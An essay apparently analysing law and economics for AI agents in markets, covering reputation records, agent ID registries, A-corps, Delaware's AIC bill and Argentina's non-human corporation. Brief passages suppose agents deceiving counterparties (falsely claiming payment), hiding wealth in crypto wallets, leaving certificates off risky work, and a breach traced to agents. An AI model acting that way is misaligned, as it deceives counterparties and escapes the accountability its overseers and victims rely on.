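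A trader can always keep the current record by deleting the latest evidence, so the trader's prospects never get worse. Traders cooperate only to improve their prospects, which can happen only a limited number of times. Once a trader's prospects are as good as they can get, the trader has nothing more to gain by cooperating. If traders live long enough, either most of them reach this point or they rarely cooperate before then.

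Hadfield and Koh report that cooperation can sometimes survive among "medium-lived" traders. Pei's theorem for that case requires cooperating to be more attractive when the partner is cheating, a condition they leave out. The opposite usually holds in ordinary selling, because buyers want to buy more from a seller whose products are good. Pei finds that such sellers never supply good products in any equilibrium that persists when people's preferences differ slightly and privately. So giving agents a moderate lifespan would not sustain cooperation in most commerce if they could erase their records. A record that counted every trade, including those without a review, would be more promising because it would reveal the gaps that Pei's traders can hide.

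Permanent, complete records can also do harm. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, in *Memory and Markets*, model sellers whose quality changes over time. Every good seller eventually has a bad spell and gets a bad record. If average quality is low, buyers then avoid that seller permanently, and in the long run the market breaks down. AI agents may fit this model well, since a software update can make a bad agent good.

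Bhaskar and Thomas (2019) show in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* that when bad records are erased after a fixed period, it is profitable to trust a defaulter whose record is about to become clean. If everyone does so, exclusion ends earlier, and the punishment unravels. They propose showing less detail, so that nobody can tell recent defaulters from those whose records are about to be cleared. For example, a register might show that an agent broke a contract in the past two years, but not when.

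Markets may not adopt such limits on their own. *Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2014) identifies conditions under which hiding borrowers' past defaults from lenders improves welfare, and finds that regulation has to require this. These theorems support having a public body control what a record shows and for how long. They also count against permanently blacklisting agents that break a contract by accident, a possibility Hadfield and Koh raise as a question.

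### Licences, private regulators and company secrets

Records help only after an agent has done something wrong, so Hadfield and Koh suggest that some agents may need a licence before they start work, as doctors and lawyers do. Agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure might have to undergo special training and testing, or trade only on approved platforms. Hadfield and Koh offer this as a conjecture and leave open who should do the licensing.

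One option is a regulatory market, which Hadfield proposed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in 2023. The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. Competition should encourage regulators to find cheaper and better methods. It could also encourage them to be lenient, since the companies they oversee are their customers. The government would therefore have to check whether regulators achieved the required outcomes and withdraw licences from those that didn't.

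A government can crash-test a car without seeing how the factory works, but Hadfield and Koh argue that judging the largest AI models requires access to their training data and methods, which companies keep secret, and that outsiders cannot afford to build copies. Tax and competition authorities already obtain confidential documents to enforce existing rules, whereas governments need the information about AI to decide whether to make rules at all. The model register Hadfield proposed in 2023 would supply some of it. Hadfield and Koh add that economists have studied patents much more thoroughly than trade secrets, so it is hard to judge how much harm weakening secrecy would do.

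### How much agents will change, and whether to keep them apart

Hadfield and Koh expect agents to reshape companies as well as markets. Companies don't grow without limit partly because people are costly to coordinate. In a model that Koh developed with Jun Chen and Matthew Elliott, lowering this cost can suddenly replace many specialised firms with a few that operate across many industries. But agents also make it cheaper to find and manage outside suppliers, as Shahidi and colleagues emphasise, which would favour smaller firms. Which costs will fall further, and so which effect will be stronger, is an empirical question.

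Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a published comment on the chapter, thinks that agents will change the economy far less than they could, perhaps for many years. He lists five hurdles:

1. People must be able to explain the task to the agent.
2. The agent must actually try to do it.
3. The plan must still work once other people and agents react to it.
4. The agent must get the information and help it needs from others.
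5. Partners, customers and regulators must allow it to act.

The first two are technical, and Bryan assumes for the sake of argument that engineers will solve them. The others depend on people and institutions. An agent buying parts for a car maker needs honest information from workers who may have reasons to hide it, and from managers whose careers depend on the agent's choice. If it negotiates a 20,000-page contract, someone has to sign a document that no human can fully understand.

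Bryan compares this to a farmer in 1885 trying to foresee what electricity and the petrol engine would do for agriculture. The farmer could easily have imagined electric light in the kitchen and a car for trips to market. The larger gains came from tractors and electric pumps, which needed new implements, bigger farms, mechanics and rural power grids. Most of these took more than thirty years to arrive.

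The tractor analogy is no guide to how long the adoption of agents will take, since software spreads much faster than tractors. Bryan's argument still supports Hadfield's interest in legal infrastructure, and he agrees that the law must find a way to attach an agent to an owner. But his argument weakens the case for rushing, because if adoption is slow, governments will have time to see which problems appear before they settle the rules.

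Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, fear in *Virtual Agent Economies* that waiting would let the wrong kind of market develop. They classify agent economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged unplanned, and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They expect the default to be an unplanned market with few barriers between it and the human one. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped to wipe about $1 trillion off share prices within minutes. Partly separate markets, perhaps with their own currency, might contain such a crash.

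Tomašev and colleagues also worry that people with better agents will get better deals, as early negotiation experiments suggest. As a remedy, they consider giving every user the same budget of agent currency and auctioning shared resources such as computing time. Ideally, nobody would then prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They acknowledge, however, that equal budgets would not make the agents equally good at bidding.

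Separation is better suited to agents that trade computing time or data with each other than to Suleyman's agent, which has to rent a warehouse and sell to human shoppers. Hadfield and Koh concentrate on agents like Suleyman's, which trade directly with people and companies. Even Tomašev and colleagues think local agent markets may need credentials and registration to deal safely with outside agents.

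## Agent IDs and AI-run companies: designs and bills of 2026

With registration, an unpaid supplier would know where to send legal papers, but somebody would still have to pay the bill. Hadfield's work allows for two arrangements. In the first, a registered person or company is legally responsible for everything the agent does. In the second, the agent has legal personhood, meaning it can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and a court can seize what it owns.

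Either could apply to Andon Market, a small San Francisco store described in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The store opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices, runs daily operations and hires staff.

Suppose Luna ordered ten times as much stock as the shop could sell. If the principal is liable for everything its agent does, whoever runs the experiment must pay. But agency law ordinarily binds a principal only to contracts that it authorised or led the counterparty to think it had authorised. When the buyer is human, a court can judge authority from job titles and trade customs, but there is no settled custom about what a program running a shop may sign.

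Accidents are difficult for a different reason. Negligence usually depends on what someone should have foreseen, and principals cannot foresee everything their agents do. The law could make principals compensate victims regardless of fault. But nobody can take specific precautions against an act they cannot foresee, so the rule would reduce unforeseeable accidents mainly by discouraging people from using agents.

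Legal personhood avoids these questions about the principal, since the agent is the party to the contract or lawsuit. But someone who wins a judgment against the agent can collect only what it owns. A principal could give risky work to an agent with no money, withdraw the profits as they arrive, and start another agent when someone sues the first. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) list this kind of evasion among the risks of personhood. They also worry that agents could hide wealth in cryptocurrency wallets, where a court may be unable to find it.

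### The August workshop's design for agent IDs

The first arrangement needs a dependable link between agent and principal. Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that Hendrycks directs, brought together 25 people from universities, AI labs, regulators, standards bodies and industry in August 2026. They designed an ID system that would work roughly as follows:

1. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which records its principal and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a licence plate, the identifier means little to a stranger.
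2. The agent also files a profile with the registry. This lists the models it runs on, the tests they have been through, the principal, and what the agent has authority to do and who gave that authority.
3. A counterparty decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular items in the profile.
4. If something goes wrong, the counterparty or an injured outsider asks the registry to trace the identifier. A neutral party can hold the most sensitive data and release it only through legal process.

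The profile would help with the problem of authority. If Luna's profile allowed orders of up to $20,000, a supplier who checked it and then accepted an order for $50,000 could hardly claim to have been misled. The supplier would also know whom to ask for approval.

Pairwise identifiers could make it harder for agents to build reputations. In existing login systems, "pairwise" usually means that each service receives a different identifier for the same user, so two services cannot combine their records on that user. If agent IDs worked the same way, a supplier could not tell that the agent placing an order had cheated another supplier a month earlier. The registry could tell, but the threat of losing trade would deter cheating only if the registry shared some of that history, perhaps through the profile.

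Hadfield and colleagues also want IDs to work for agents that split, merge or copy themselves, and for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They don't explain how a registry would meet this requirement.

The design needs no new law or government body, and companies could start building it from existing standards. Hadfield's earlier proposal called for compulsory public registration, with penalties for counterparties who failed to check it. She may still favour compulsory registration, since the design came from a workshop and the same article suggests that agents could be required to show ID before they open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

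Voluntary and compulsory registration would still differ in what they could enforce. A voluntary registry can refuse or withdraw an identifier, banks and marketplaces can turn away agents that have none, and a court can order the registry to reveal an agent's principal. But nobody breaks the law by running an unregistered agent or selling to one, so the system would cover principals who want to be trusted but not those who want to hide. Investigators eventually traced the agents behind the recent breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that an operator who covers its tracks could be harder to find. Compulsory registration would at least make it an offence to trade without registering, and every law-abiding counterparty would stop dealing with an agent whose registration was revoked.

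### A-corps and the agent's own incentives

An ID gives an agent what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. They also want agents to have thick identity, so that legal penalties can influence the agents themselves. In March 2026 they proposed the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to provide both.

Humans own an A-corp and AI systems run it. The owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate. The manager can grant narrower permissions to other agents, for example to order stock but not to borrow money. An act legally belongs to the A-corp only if it carries the certificate. A supplier who sees a valid certificate knows the contract binds the A-corp, and can trace the A-corp to its owners. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

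Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Whatever an agent's goals are, it needs money, energy and above all computing power to achieve them, and the A-corp would hold these. A manager that gave control to an agent with different goals could lose them all. It therefore has reason to share control sparingly, audit its subordinates and test any new copies it makes. A-corps that neglect this should run out of money, leaving those whose managers work toward the same goals. The survivors will avoid wrongdoing that leads to damages, even if none of the AIs running them cares about the law, because damages use up resources they need.

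The argument depends on long-run competition, and in the meantime badly organised A-corps would fail and leave their debts unpaid. It also depends on managers having long-term goals. An agent whose task ends on Friday has little use for computing power after that, so it loses little if a court then takes that computing power away.

The certificate also works better for contracts than for accidents or break-ins, because the victims of those have no chance to check for one. If the law doesn't attribute an act without a certificate to anyone, or at least not to the A-corp, a manager has a reason to leave the certificate off its riskiest work.

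Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that tort, contract and agency law cannot close a similar gap alone, because they presuppose ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and establish who had authority. He also requires funds to pay claims where agents handle money or create serious risks. An A-corp has an owner, a certificate and a pool of assets, which meet most of these requirements. Tracing causes is harder, because a certificate can prove that an A-corp placed an order but not that the order caused a later loss. Werbach's conditions would let a court decide a case and compensate a victim, while Arbel and colleagues also want the agent to behave differently the next time.

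### Delaware's draft bill

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering a bill to create its own form of AI-run company. According to Spotlight Delaware (2026), the principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington. Hadfield did not draft the bill. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager. An AIC could own property, sue and be sued, and carry on any lawful business except banking.

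At first AICs would exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial lasting 30 months, in which no single test could run longer than 24 months. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would choose the participants. It could exempt them from particular Delaware rules and licences if the responsible agency agreed. Hadfield and Koh, by contrast, suggest adding licences for agents in risky fields.

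Each AIC would have a single owner, called its member. A public certificate would name the member and a registered agent (a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company), so an unpaid supplier could find out who owns the company and where to send legal papers. The registered agent would need a staffed office in Delaware and more than 50 ordinary clients, which should keep out firms set up to disappear.

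An individual could in principle be a member of an AIC, but only organisations formed in Delaware could apply to join the trial, and each applicant would have to serve as the member of its own AIC. The public record could therefore name as the member a limited liability company whose own owners are hidden.

The AI manager would have to document every action in a signed record, and the participant would keep its records for at least two years after leaving the trial. Some claims against a dissolved AIC could come up to three years after it published notice of its dissolution, so the signed records might be gone by then.

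#### What the agent knew and intended

Fraud and some other wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, which is hard to prove about a neural network. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, courts would presume that an agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would reasonably foresee, even if nobody foresaw that the agent would act that way. If an agent falsely told a supplier that it had paid, the supplier would not need evidence of the software's state of mind.

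Courts would also presume that the agent and the AIC knew whatever the agent could derive from its structure, abilities and training. A model trained on published patents, for example, might count as knowing about all of them. Neither presumption covers the member, so they would make it easier to win a case against the company but no easier to reach the member's money.

#### How far the liability shield goes

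An AIC alone would be liable for its debts. A claimant could not hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was the member's tool or agent, provided the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when it acted. To meet that standard, it would need, among other things, enough capital for its line of business and assets that exceeded its liabilities by more than a minimum amount. The Secretary of State would set that minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

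The member would lose protection by using the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or by allowing business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. A violation would count as willful even if the member did not know, but should have known, that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. Other laws could still make members liable for their own conduct, which might include setting up an agent carelessly.

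A hypothetical example shows why the minimum matters. Suppose a project will earn the member $50,000 but has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, so the project should not go ahead. But if the member can lose only the $20,000 it put into the AIC, its expected loss is $2,000, and it still expects to profit. Deterring the member would require it to have more than $500,000 at stake, and paying the victims in full would take $1 million. A court might decide that $20,000 was too little capital for such a business, but only after the damage had occurred.

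Two other provisions are hard to reconcile. The member must add whatever capital the AIC needs to stay adequately capitalized, and creditors may enforce that duty. Read literally, this means that if an AIC lost a $1 million lawsuit, its member would have to put in enough to cover the loss, and the shield would protect very little. But the draft also frees the member from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" when membership is the only ground for that liability. Which provision prevails may matter more to victims than the size of the minimum.

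The draft covers the shutdown of an agent better than Hadfield's 2026 article on registration, which left the matter open. Applicants must explain how they would fulfil or transfer their obligations if officials ended the test early, and must be technically able to terminate the agent. Officials could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved.

Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had yet introduced the draft bill in the General Assembly. Lawmakers expect to take it up in January, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. The bill needs a three-fifths vote in both houses because each AIC would owe an annual tax of $1,000.

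### Argentina's non-human corporation

In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the general corporations law of 1972. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the bill would create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. It could sign contracts and hold assets, and unlike an AIC, which must always have an owner, it would not need human shareholders.

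Even the most autonomous version, which would keep its records on a blockchain, needs a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature. It needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Where money-laundering rules apply, it also needs a human compliance officer. Directors would still be accountable for any AI they set up or oversee.

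The promoter's liability is stronger than anything Delaware would impose on a member, but it may cover only obligations from the company's formation. In that case, a supplier who goes unpaid two years later might have no claim on the promoter. The company would have no shareholders to add capital, so the supplier would have to rely on the company's assets or show that a director was at fault. The bill was still under consideration in late August, according to Hadfield and colleagues.

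### The critics and the replies

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human creates the liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Suleyman, whose test gave Hadfield her main example, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei answered that regulators would find a named legal entity easier to control than unaccountable software.

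Milei's answer partly addresses Suleyman's objection, since ships and companies have had legal standing without anyone thinking they deserved it. It is weaker against Harari's, because a regulator can identify an AI-run company and still have nobody to punish. Critics of the bill point out that the threat of prosecution means little to an algorithm. Arbel and colleagues would reply that losing resources matters to any agent with goals. That claim needs testing more than the rest of their argument.

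James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 about the state's plan for AI-run companies. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer fears that the plan could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions. He asked for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the liability shield too generous and its justification underdeveloped.

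Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, denies that the aim is to shield anyone and says the state wants to define who is liable. But Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield would be a company's incentive to join the trial, as it is for anyone who forms a limited liability company. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though both can be true if the shield rewards owners who put up enough capital and keep good records. Much would then depend on the minimum capital required, which nobody has set.

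In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that without a jurisdiction that supervises them, agent businesses will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Both have an interest in the plan, as The Next Web noted in *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026). Patibanda-Sanchez would help run the trial, and John Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework. The state would not tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai. Delaware also earns about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new type of company would add to that revenue.

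An Ohio bill would instead bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers or managers, according to WVIA (2026). Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people and companies from shifting blame onto software.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise to test agent commerce "in daylight", but most of what participants send to officials would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Complaints and investigation results would not become public records either. Anyone about to deal with an AIC would receive its member's contact details, a warning that the state does not endorse it and instructions for making a complaint, but would not be able to find out how many others had complained. The committee would publish a final report, but too late to help people decide whether to trade during the trial. This secrecy would remove much of the information that lets a bad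 reputation deter cheating.

It is also unclear whether any of this is necessary. Hadfield and colleagues describe several advantages of personhood, such as making others more willing to trade with an agent because they can sue it. But they think existing tort, property and company law could hold people accountable for agents without giving agents rights, and they leave open whether the benefits of personhood exceed the costs. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says the Delaware plan "seems like a solution in search of a problem". Nay's own argument gives Hoffman some support, because Nay wrote in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly stopped an AI agent from operating a company.

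Andon Market is an easy case for existing law, because an unpaid supplier can visit the premises and look for whoever set up the experiment. A harder case would be an agent with no premises and a principal who wants to stay hidden, where Werbach's missing preconditions matter more. Delaware's trial would reveal little about shops like Andon Market, because participants could test an AIC only with counterparties, which the draft defines as organisations, not individuals. An AIC could buy stock like Luna's from a wholesaler but apparently could not sell it to individual shoppers.
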